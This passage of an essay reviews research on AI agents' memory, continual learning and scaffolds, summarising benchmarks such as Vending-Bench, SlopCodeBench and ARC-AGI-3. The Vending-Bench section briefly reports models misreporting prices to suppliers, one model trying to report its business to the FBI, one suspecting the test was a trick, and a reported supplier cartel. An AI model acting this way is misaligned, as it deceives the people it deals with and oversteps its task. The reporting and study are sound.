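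The fourth method is to summarise. When the context window fills up, the model condenses hours of work into a few thousand tokens and continues from the summary. This preserves the current state of the work quite well, but over a month the agent will be summarising its own summaries, and it will lose the reason for the batches if any one of them leaves it out. If each summary had a 95% chance of including the reason, the chance of it lasting through twenty would be only 36%.

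### Testing memory by what agents do with it

Early tests mostly measured recall. LongMemEval (2025) had 500 questions about past chats between a user and an assistant. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, which feeds text to a system piece by piece and tests four abilities. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) lists these as accurate retrieval, learning during the test, long-range understanding, and selective forgetting. None of the methods tested in the MemoryAgentBench paper had mastered all four.

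Newer tests put more weight on using memories correctly. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) has questions that require combining information from several sessions while ignoring memories that later events have made invalid. In *MemoryArena* (2026), agents do a series of tasks in which later ones depend on what they learned in earlier ones. The paper notes that most tests of agents consist of separate, single-session tasks, which don't need persistent memory. High scores on those tests therefore don't show that an agent could manage a month of connected work.

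*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) compared versions of all four methods on the same tasks, using agents in simulated customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. For example, a user might agree on a refund in one session but tell the agent not to pay it yet. In a later session, the agent had to pay the right amount, which it could find only in its memory of the first session. Some tasks required several facts at once, and others required a fact that the user had since revised.

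Without memory, an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, never succeeded at these tasks, although it completed 83% to 100% of the tasks that required nothing from earlier sessions. With memory, it succeeded at 55% to 100% of the easiest dependent tasks. This is a clear example of a missing piece, but Mishra and Mishra designed the tasks to require memory. They checked that the agent could not look up the fact anywhere else, whereas in a real office it could often ask the customer again.

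The table gives percentage success rates on the harder tasks for customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, in that order. The notes in this experiment were a list of facts, and new values overwrote old ones.

| Memory method | Several facts needed | Revised fact needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the window | 60 / 100 / 95 | 95 to 100 |
| Retrieval | 30 / 95 / 100 | 70 / 35 / 45 |
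| Notes (list of facts) | 80 / 40 / 75 | 95 / 75 / 100 |
| Summaries | 30 / 100 / 90 | 100 / 70 / 100 |

Each figure seems to rest on only about twenty tasks, so small differences mean little. Still, no method is best in every case. Keeping everything in the context window loses no information, but the agent that did so still failed 40% of the customer-support tasks that needed several facts. Retrieval did badly on revised facts for the same reason that the maintenance agent might confuse its two batch sizes.

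The retrieval results also show how hard it is to separate a failure of memory from a failure of judgement. On the tasks with a revised fact, the search found the current value 55 times, apparently out of 60, but the agent acted on it only 30 times. By the product rule, a perfect search would have raised success from 50% to just 55%, while an agent that always used what the search found would have reached 92%. Judgement therefore looks like the bottleneck, but the same model did far better when its notes held only the latest value, so a better-organised memory also solved most of the problem. Mishra and Mishra report that a brief check with the much newer Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern.

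Their experiment also bears on whether a poor version of memory is useful, as Christiano's argument requires. They first ran everything with crude versions of each method. Keyword search was still useful, coming within 10 to 25 percentage points of the better search on revised facts. But a summary that just cut text off was nearly useless, scoring 0, 15 and 0, compared with 100, 70 and 100 for a summary written by a language model.

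### Remembering 115 million tokens

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested memory for something closer to what a person learns in a month on the job. Its 451 questions covered what an experienced colleague would know about particular websites, such as the steps in a common task or the pitfalls for newcomers. The answers were scattered through records of agents' past work, with up to about 500 records and 115 million tokens per question. A memory system had to pick out the relevant evidence, and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, then answered from it.

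With no memory, the model got 1.3% right. The best plain retrieval system raised this to 48.5%, and a more elaborate one that kept separate stores of observations, events and notes reached 57.8%. OpenAI's coding agent Codex reached 69.3% by searching the records as ordinary files. Wu and colleagues then gave the coding agent written instructions, an index and some helper scripts, which brought it to 72.5%. However, it took about two minutes per question, while plain retrieval took less than a second. That delay is acceptable when an agent is looking up an old piece of code but too long when it is talking to a customer.

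Wu and colleagues also tested the case where the memory system always finds the right records. Given only the relevant records, GPT-5.4-mini answered 65% of the questions correctly (this trial left out trick questions with false premises). When the researchers also picked out the right passages and added notes, it reached 86%, but it still got fewer than half of the questions about recurring pitfalls right. So better recall would help a lot, but an agent with perfect recall would still make mistakes that an experienced colleague might not.

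### Why long-running agents fail

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, started from a version of the missing-piece argument. They wondered why such clever models had not become digital co-workers, and cited a suggestion by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the models lacked *long-term coherence*, the ability to keep a task on track for a long time. To test this, they had models run a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500, paid $2 a day, and had to do the easy jobs of ordering stock, setting prices and collecting the takings. Its context window held only 30,000 tokens, but it could save unlimited notes.

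The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, against $844 for the one person who tried. But every model had runs that failed, usually for the same reason. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the model tried to fill the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. It then decided that something had gone badly wrong. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI. It could have recovered by checking the stock again later, so the failure looks like bad judgement about information it still had.

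Backlund and Petersson also argue from timing that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns. Across nine models, the day the window filled up had almost no correlation with the day sales stopped (0.167). This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its window filled. By then it had lost a lot of early text, so forgetting could have contributed. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro are better evidence, since on average they stopped selling before their windows were full, when no text had yet dropped out. Notes did not necessarily help either. Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never looked at it again, although the writing may have helped it think.

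Andon Labs' newer *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. It also gives every model better tools for notes and reminders, yet the results vary widely. GPT-6 Astra ended the year with an average of $15,515, while Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives $5,422 for Claude Fable 5.1 and $35 for Grok 4.3. The best models stay active all year and get good prices from suppliers, but they still earn far less than the $63,000 Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page.

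Many of the known failures again come from poor judgement. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs' explanation that GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much and once paid a firm that turned out to have closed. Claude Fable 5.2 had nearly the opposite problem. It came only twelfth in November 2026, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It remembered the original Vending-Bench paper, suspected that closures and complaints were tricks, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

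Models also forget things. Andon Labs says they misremember prices "all the time", so it counts a false claim to a supplier as a lie only if the true price was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Nobody seems to have worked out how much money each kind of error costs. *AutoVend* (2026), a similar test, points out that final results alone reveal little about why an agent failed.

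### Code that gets worse

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studa situation much like the maintenance agent's. An agent writes a program and then extends it several times as the requirements change. Its project folder carries over between steps but its conversation does not, so the reasons for earlier decisions are lost unless they are in the folder.

None of the 15 models got through every step of any of the 36 problems, which had 196 steps in total. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the steps. This measure is strict because an early mistake can also fail every later step. Without the tests carried over from earlier steps, the figure is 28.1%. The code usually got worse too. In about three quarters of runs, it became more repetitive and more of its complexity ended up in a few oversized functions.

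Forgetting the reasons for earlier decisions may explain some of this, but the agents also made poor choices about code they could see. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 let the main function grow from 38 lines to 240, with nearly identical code for each of seven options. Telling the agents to avoid bad habits made their code cleaner at the start but mostly did not slow the decline. Orlanski and colleagues varied the instructions but not the memory, so their results can't show how much better the agents would have done if they had remembered their earlier reasoning.

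Agents can sometimes keep a long project going with the memory they have. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 directed over 1,000 other agents for eight days and produced a working operating system. Anthropic chose to publicise this one success, and the project started from an empty folder, so the agents had no old decisions by other people to recall. Even so, a lack of memory probably doesn't make long projects impossible.

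### Products before and after memory

If memory alone were holding AI back, its arrival in products should have caused a visible jump. ChatGPT and Claude now have memory features, which typically summarise past conversations and add the summary to the context window of each new one. No published comparison seems to isolate how these features affected use or success at tasks. Total use would be a poor guide because developers also released better models and other features over the same period. Similarly, Mishra and Mishra tested their own versions of each memory method because a product's score also depends on its prompts and other engineering.

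Vending-Bench 2 is a rough substitute. All its models have tools for keeping notes, and the record balance has still risen almost linearly, by about $822 a month. Better models must account for much of that rise, though they may be better partly because they use their notes more sensibly. This counts against the idea that agents needed only a place to write things down.

A much better kind of memory might still produce a jump. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* treats it as a real possibility that notes, retrieval and longer context windows will be enough, just as aeroplanes turned out not to need flapping wings. But it also suggests that rereading notes may only let a model recombine what it already understands. In that case, the maintenance agent could look up why every odd piece of code was there and still be no better at its job than on the first day.

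## Would learning on the job bring a sudden rise in AI's value?

*Continual learning* is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without the loss of earlier abilities. It requires more than memory. After six months in a job, a good video editor remembers her employer's requests and has also become better at editing his videos, in ways that neither of them could fully write down.

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, argued that what AI most lacks is the ability to learn on the job. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build AI tools for his podcast to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. These short, text-only tasks should suit a language model, but he rated the models five out of ten at them. The bigger problem was that the models didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and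 thinking about what his audience likes, but all he could do with a model was rewrite its instructions.

### A saxophone lesson in writing

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play and fails too, so the teacher improves the notes for the one after. The notes are like a prompt, and each student is like a new session. Patel thinks nobody would ever learn this way, however good the notes became, because playing depends on trying, listening and adjusting.

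He concedes that models adapt within a session. When he wrote essays with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, but its suggestions improved after he showed it his own versions. The improvement was gone by the next session. Developers can also train a model further with reinforcement learning, but someone has to build a practice environment for each small part of the job, which his editors did not need.

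Patel guessed that if AI progress stopped at the level of mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. But he expected "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once developers solved continual learning. AI could then learn jobs as people do, and copies working in different jobs could pool what they learned, so one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. He thought this AI might quickly become a superintelligence even if nobody improved its algorithms any further.

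Patel makes most of the missing-piece argument. The models' other skills are worth little to him without the ability to learn on the job, so he still pays a person to rewrite transcripts, and he has found that prompts are no substitute for learning. But he did not expect this ability to arrive suddenly. Developers have good reason to release an innovation as soon as it partly works, so he predicted that a broken early version would come first and give plenty of warning before a full solution. He gave even odds that AI would be able, by 2032, to learn any white-collar job as well as a person does.

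Patel seems willing to pay for a tool only once it is good enough, since one that is half as good as an editor doesn't save him half an editor's pay. If most customers were like him, AI's value could still jump, but a company with thousands of routine invoices might well pay for the broken early version.

### Patel's view six months later

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel explained why he expected no single breakthrough. He compared continual learning to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning could be powerful, and developers have been improving it ever since. Patel expected some company to release a product in 2026 that it called continual learning, and he thought this would be real progress, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. He also expected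 competitors to work out how the first version operated and soon copy it, so he didn't expect the first company to dominate the market.

He also doubted that learning on the job would be the last gap. He expected AI companies to have made significant progress on it by 2030 and to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year. But he also expected to be explaining then that AI still needed some "X, Y, and Z" before it could automate all knowledge work, because developers had already supplied general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning, which people had once thought would be enough.

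Patel infers from how AI companies spend their money that human-level learning isn't close. They pay a chain of suppliers to build environments in which models practice using a web browser or Excel, which would be pointless if models were about to learn these skills on the job. Patel accepts that, for common tools, teaching a skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it, but he thinks most jobs depend heavily on skills particular to one company. For example, a biologist he met has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do that. But the training would fit only one laboratory's way of preparing slides, and her next small task would need another round.

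The macrophage example also makes pooling look less powerful, because the knowledge that most needs to be learned on the job is often the least useful to other copies. If the biologist's AI assistant learns the quirks of her slides, a copy in another laboratory gains little from it. Companies may also refuse to share what an assistant has learned about their business.

Patel himself now expects diminishing returns from pooling. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, and the next thousand would add less. In a simple model, each copy has a chance $p$ of meeting a particular situation in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $N$ copies meets it is

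$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is 1%, at least one of a thousand copies is almost certain to meet the situation, so the next 999,000 add practically nothing. If $p$ is one in a million, the chance that at least one copy meets it is only 0.1% with a thousand copies, but 63% with a million. Pooling on a huge scale therefore helps mainly in jobs where very rare situations matter a lot, which is perhaps truer of practicing medicine than of making slides for a consulting firm.

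The pooled knowledge might also arrive in instalments. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, suggested to Patel that agents might do jobs, then bring what they learned back to a central model, which would absorb it in batches. To customers, each update would look much like an ordinary new release.

### Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and other critics

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Patel's June essay but thought that reinforcement learning could work much as human learning does. In a reply reprinted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he guesses that people on the job mostly notice when something went well or badly and adjust. A model could do the same, but less well for now, because models are less reliable at judging their own work, which Greenblatt calls *self-verification*, and have lower *sample efficiency*, meaning they learn less from each experience. He regards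 both as differences of degree that have been shrinking. If he is right, learning on the job should also improve gradually.

Greenblatt also thought that something other than learning limits AI on most useful tasks. His example was software engineering, where the agents of mid-2025 could not match people who had three hours for a task. People can learn little on the job in three hours, so better learning would not have closed that gap. This objection has weakened as time horizons have grown, because a model that can manage longer tasks is more likely to be limited by how well it learns.

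Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who collected these replies, blames some of Patel's trouble on lack of effort. If a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel could start every session with old rewrites. Mowshowitz adds that many employees take years to become worth what they are paid, and that hardly anybody has put that much effort into teaching an AI one job. His argument is fair for preferences, which examples can convey, but it's less clear that examples would teach judgment that the employer cannot demonstrate.

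Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, came closest to predicting that learning on the job would arrive suddenly. He thought the lack of it was the sort of limitation that holds until somebody discovers "a magic trick" and then abruptly disappears, though he didn't say what the trick might be.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, expected developers to rely on crude methods until a better one arrived. In that scenario, they train their models further on new data every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. A more elegant method takes over partway through 2027. In his reply to Patel, Kokotajlo put even odds on humanlike learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expected AI programmers to speed up research enormously. Patel finds it implausible that automated researchers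 without a child's ability to learn would work out how to give AI that ability. Even if Kokotajlo is right, daily training would already have brought some of the benefit, so the final method would add less.

### Why new training erases old skills

A neural network stores what it knows in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and each weight contributes to many abilities. When a developer trains a network on a new task $B$, each step changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error on $B$:

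$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\nabla L_B(w)$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $L_B$ is the error on task $B$, $\nabla L_B$ is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The formula does not include the error on an older task $A$, so the step can increase that error.

A network with two weights can show the effect. It multiplies its first input by $w_1$ and its second by $w_2$, then adds the results. For task $A$, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the right answer is 2, which the network has learned to give with both weights at 1. For task $B$, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 3. Training on $B$ raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ unchanged, because the second input is zero. The network now gets $B$ right but answers 4 on $A$. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, so the network had enough capacity for both. It lost $A$ because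 the training on $B$ included no examples of $A$.

This is called *catastrophic forgetting*. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes it as an important reason why continual learning, which comes naturally to the brain, is so hard for artificial networks. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the discovery to experiments in 1989, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that large language models are no less prone to it.

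Researchers have several partial remedies. They can mix old examples into the new training, which is called replay, discourage changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, or add new parts to the network and leave the old parts alone. In the example above, replay would produce the weights 3 and −1. But to protect all of a large model's abilities this way, a developer would have to keep replaying examples that fairly represent them, separately for every customer whose assistant had learned something different.

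Another problem besides forgetting is what researchers call loss of plasticity. Amii, a Canadian research institute, describes experiments in which networks trained on one new task after another gradually lost the ability to learn at all, and couldn't even relearn what they had forgotten. An assistant with this problem might do well in its first months on a job and then stop improving.

Storing a note avoids both problems because it leaves the weights unchanged, and the user can read the note and delete it if it is wrong. But notes can also interfere with one another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an agent repaired code in twelve rounds and stored lessons as it went. Restricting it to lessons from the same family of tasks, with everything else held fixed, raised its average score from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger set of trials, the agent with separate stores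 beat one that never stored anything by 0.055 and one with a single shared store by 0.063, so sharing a store was slightly worse than storing nothing.

### Networks that change as they read

Researchers have built networks whose weights keep changing during use. *Titans*, a Google design from the end of 2024, adds a small memory network to a language model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains how it works. The model reads a long text in segments. For each new segment, it first retrieves anything relevant to it from the memory network, which stores information from earlier segments, and adds this to its input. The memory network then tries to predict the associations in the new segment. If its predictions are poor, the text counts as surprising, and the network changes its weights slightly to store it. Older associations fade. During its original training, the whole model learns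 what is worth storing and how fast to forget.

After further training for the test, a Titans model correctly answered over 90% of questions that required combining facts scattered through a million tokens. That is impressive for a small system, but even the largest version had only 760 million weights.

*Nested Learning*, a 2025 paper by the same researchers, goes further with a design called Hope. An ordinary language model works at two speeds. Its attention mechanism adapts instantly to the text in front of it but keeps nothing afterwards, while its weights stay fixed after training. Hope adds speeds in between with a chain of blocks. Each block keeps its weights fixed for a stretch of text and then updates them once, with shorter stretches for faster blocks. New information enters the fast blocks first, and some of it reaches the slow ones, which change less and so protect older knowledge.

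The researchers added blocks of this kind to Llama 3, an existing language model, trained it further, and had it learn to translate two little-used languages, Manchu and then Kalamang. When an ordinary model learned both from its context window, the second language largely displaced the first. The version with three speeds did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language.

Both experiments mainly test how much a model retains of what it has read, and neither shows a model getting better at a job over months. A commenter on the essay about the overhang thinks the main obstacle is training data, since books and documents contain few examples of somebody failing, getting feedback and improving. If so, a network that can update itself might still be poor at learning from its mistakes.

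Cost is a problem too. AI companies save money by serving many users at once from one set of weights, which lets their computers process the requests together. Much of that saving disappears if every user's weights differ. The problem would be greater with Hope, in which almost every weight can change, than with Titans, which changes only its memory network.

### How much do agents improve with experience?

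*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured learning by giving AI systems series of related problems. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. An agent that works this out early needs fewer searches later. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned is now wrong.

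A strong model could score well on such a test without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore gave each system the same problems twice, once in order with its earlier experience and once with a fresh start each time. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that experience brought:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{experienced}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

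where each $r$ is an average score. A system that scores 0.40 fresh and 0.55 with experience, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%. The table shows some of the average gains over six kinds of work.

| Model and method | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, keeps everything | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the Claude Code agent | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| GPT-5.4, keeps everything | 20.1% | $18.40 |
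| Claude Opus 4.7, keeps everything | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes its own notes | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4, keeps a playbook of lessons | 8.6% | $62.80 |

Keeping the whole record in the context window worked best. The margins of error overlap, but Opus 4.7 gained no more than the older and cheaper Sonnet 4.6, so learning did not simply follow general ability. The best system clearly improved at forecasting sales and tracking radio transmitters, but it gained almost nothing at poker, epidemiology or work on an unfamiliar codebase. A common failure was to settle on a wrong conclusion early and keep it despite feedback.

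If a gain of 25% carried over to Patel's transcripts, a tool that started at five out of ten would average a little over six, which probably wouldn't be enough to replace his editor. The comparison is rough, since the benchmark has only tens of problems in each series and nobody knows how close to the maximum a perfect learner could get. Asawa and colleagues also didn't test any method that changes a model's weights.

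How much agents gain also depends on how useful one task is for the next. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared series built so that later tasks reuse parts of earlier solutions with series that had no such guarantee. Differences between memory designs were clear only in the first kind. In the second, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made the agents worse. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), which uses five series of 100 tasks, found that working through the tasks in order generally helped, but how much varied widely by model and subject. In a real job, presumably some tasks build on each other and many don't.

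*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, covers work closer to a professional's, with 120 jobs of five assignments each. An agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the jobs, even with feedback and a second try after each failure. These scores understate how reliably it passed the assignments it reached, because failing one also forfeits all the later ones. A constant 76% chance of passing each assignment it reached would give about the same overall score and complete 25% of the jobs. Across the systems tested, the feedback and second try raised the typical score by 5.3 points, but this gain comes from correcting a single piece of work and doesn't measure what an agent carries over to the next.

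### Sutton's alternative

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks the field has gone wrong by treating learning as a feature to add later. In July, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reported that he had started a company, Oak Lab, which hopes to build an agent that runs on 20 watts. His co-founder is his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent learned in training is therefore only an approximation, and the agent has to keep updating it.

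Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used parts of a network so they can learn something new. If he is right, one large obstacle to learning on the job could be removed quickly, and language model developers could use the solution too.

But Sutton thinks language models lack more than continual learning. He says they represent about a quarter of intelligence. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes his view that deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking". In the design he presented in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), agents plan with their own model of the world, form their own abstractions and learn how to generalise, and every component learns all the time. If all of that is necessary, continual learning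 alone would leave today's systems well short, and a sudden advance would look more like the discovery of a secret sauce.

### The overhang argument

An *overhang* is unused capability that one further advance would release. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that language models may have one, because nothing connects their two large memories, the context window and the weights. If Titans, Hope or some other method connects them, and no other large obstacle turns up, models could quickly start to accumulate skills over long tasks and from use by customers. The essay says this could produce a "step change in general capability".

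The essay's own precedent for continual learning, the reinforcement training behind the thinking models of late 2024, was less abrupt. Many people credit that training with speeding up the growth of METR's time horizon, whose doubling time fell from about seven months to between four and five. Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 11, while doubling every four and a half months multiplies it by about 40. The difference is very large, but it builds up over the two years.

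The results from *Continual Learning Bench* also cast doubt on how much of models' ability goes unused only because they can't learn on the job. The best agents had their earlier experience in the context window, where they could use it immediately, and still missed most of the possible gain. When an agent drew the wrong lesson from the database, it needed to judge its own mistakes better, a skill Greenblatt calls self-verification. Writing the same lesson into its weights would only make the error harder to remove. Still, the essay may be right that changing the weights lets a model form new concepts that it couldn't get from any amount of text in the window. The benchmark didn't test this, since the models' weights never changed.

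There is also little evidence from products. According to the essay, no frontier model in January 2026 could learn by updating its weights while in use. Nine months later, all 17 systems in *Continual Learning Exam* had fixed weights. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) proposes continual learning as a service for agents already at work, but no general assistant on the market seems to keep learning each customer's job in its weights, so nobody can yet compare sales or usefulness before and after such learning is added. Spam filters and systems that rank advertisements have long updated on new data, but each does one narrow task, so they are little help in estimating how much more valuable learning would make an AI bookkeeper.

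According to the essay, learning on the job will probably be used first where its costs are easiest to bear. A developer could produce one update and give it to everybody, for example to keep a model current with the news. Companies might then pay for their own versions, trained continually on their code, documents and internal messages. A firm that pays engineers over $200,000 a year could afford this long before a podcaster could, so even a sudden technical success would probably spread to customers over several years.

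## Can software around a model supply what the model lacks?

Even if nobody can update a model's weights on the job, a developer can change the software that runs it, called a *scaffold* or *harness*. This software gives the model tools, notes and checks, which might make up for the missing piece before the model itself improves.

### How a scaffold works

On its own, a language model only produces text. A scaffold is a program that turns the model into an agent by calling it in a loop. The program sends the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs text that names an action, such as opening a file. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs text saying the task is finished or the program reaches a step limit.

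With a scaffold, the office assistant could look up which of the two Leeds customers had written, find the price, add the tax with a calculator and draft the letter. The program could then check the letter's price against the firm's price list and return the draft if they differed. Most scaffolds also store some state, such as the notes and summaries described earlier. Some use several copies of a model. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes Arcgentica, a scaffold in which one copy plans but never acts. Other copies do parts of the work and send back short summaries so that the planner's context window doesn't fill up.

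Checks are useful because they let the program try again. Suppose a model gets a step right with probability $p$, and that the check accepts every right answer but also lets through a share $f$ of the wrong ones. If the program retries until the check accepts something, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

A scaffold can make a model retry a step until an answer passes a check. If the model is right 30% of the time, the accepted answer will be right 100% of the time with a perfect check, 81% with a check that misses a tenth of the errors, and 30% with a check that accepts everything. So a scaffold can make up for unreliable work if something can recognise mistakes. It can't help with a step the model never gets right, and it is little use for judging whether a letter is tactful unless somebody can write a test for tact.

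A scaffold can restore lost information only if the information still exists somewhere. In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) gave a small OpenAI model 200 short episodes in which it saw a fact early and needed it later. With the full history, the model always answered correctly. When the scaffold dropped old turns, the model still always succeeded if it could look the fact up again. If it couldn't, it succeeded in only 15 of 200 episodes (7.5%), about the same as guessing. Telling the model to carry forward anything important raised this to 28.5%, and most of the remaining failures occurred because it hadn't written the fact down.

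Developers had found ways to get more out of finished models well before this. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published results on tools, prompting, scaffolds and similar additions. They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have brought the same improvement. Most additions were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. If developers were increasing training compute fourfold every year, a fivefold increase would take about 14 months and a twentyfold increase about 26. These gains are useful but far smaller than the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts looked for, and each addition helped with only some kinds of task.

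### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

The best-known recent comparison uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, ran the same model in two harnesses. Its report on the results is *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model company's own methods, which for Astra meant preserving its private reasoning between requests and summarising long conversations (*compaction*). ARC Prize tested six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

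| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 percentage points. The better results also cost less. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Adapter runs used about half as many tokens.

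The two harnesses differ in more than memory, so this result does not measure the value of memory alone. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest turns once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retained reasoning and compaction together raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Part of the gain may come from a less crowded context window, and part from running the model in the conditions it learned in, since OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view.

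The bottom row of the table is also hard to explain by retained reasoning alone. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra presumably had little private reasoning to retain, yet it still gained more than 60 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this run beat the best Standard run by 34 points.

Lencevicius tried to attribute the 63-point gap between the harnesses to individual components by changing one at a time, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. Replacing dropped turns with summaries, while still inviting the model to take notes, closed 86% of the gap. Without the invitation, summaries closed only 43%, and replaying the model's own reasoning closed the other 57%. Reasoning replay therefore looks essential if the model isn't taking notes, but if it is, only 14% of the gap is left to close. These results fit the idea that notes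 and retained reasoning substitute for each other, but the evidence is thin, with one run per game in each configuration, and Astra might behave differently.

The scoring rule makes the gap harder to interpret. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, give the score for a level as

$$S = \min\left(\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,\ 1.15\right)$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the agent took and $h$ is a typical number for people. Later levels count for more, and a game's total can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Because of the square, an agent that takes twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the marks. An agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than people would score 63%, about the same as Astra's best Standard result. So a score of 62.7% doesn't mean that Astra failed 37% of the games, and a harness that just saved it from repeating moves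 could raise the score a good deal. ARC Prize also publishes single runs, not averages.

This deficit was largely a product of the test. ChatGPT and Codex already used both settings, so their users didn't see a jump from 62.7% to 99.9%. The comparison is better evidence of how much removing a component can hurt a system than of a gain still to come.

Other models' scores varied widely. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model's July score as 30.2%, then the record, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, 97.5% for Gemini 4 Argon and 72.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but 10.1% for Grok 4.7 and 2.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The list doesn't separate the two harnesses, and it uses the Adapter score for Astra, so it can't show how much of the difference between models is due to software.

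### Same model, different scaffold

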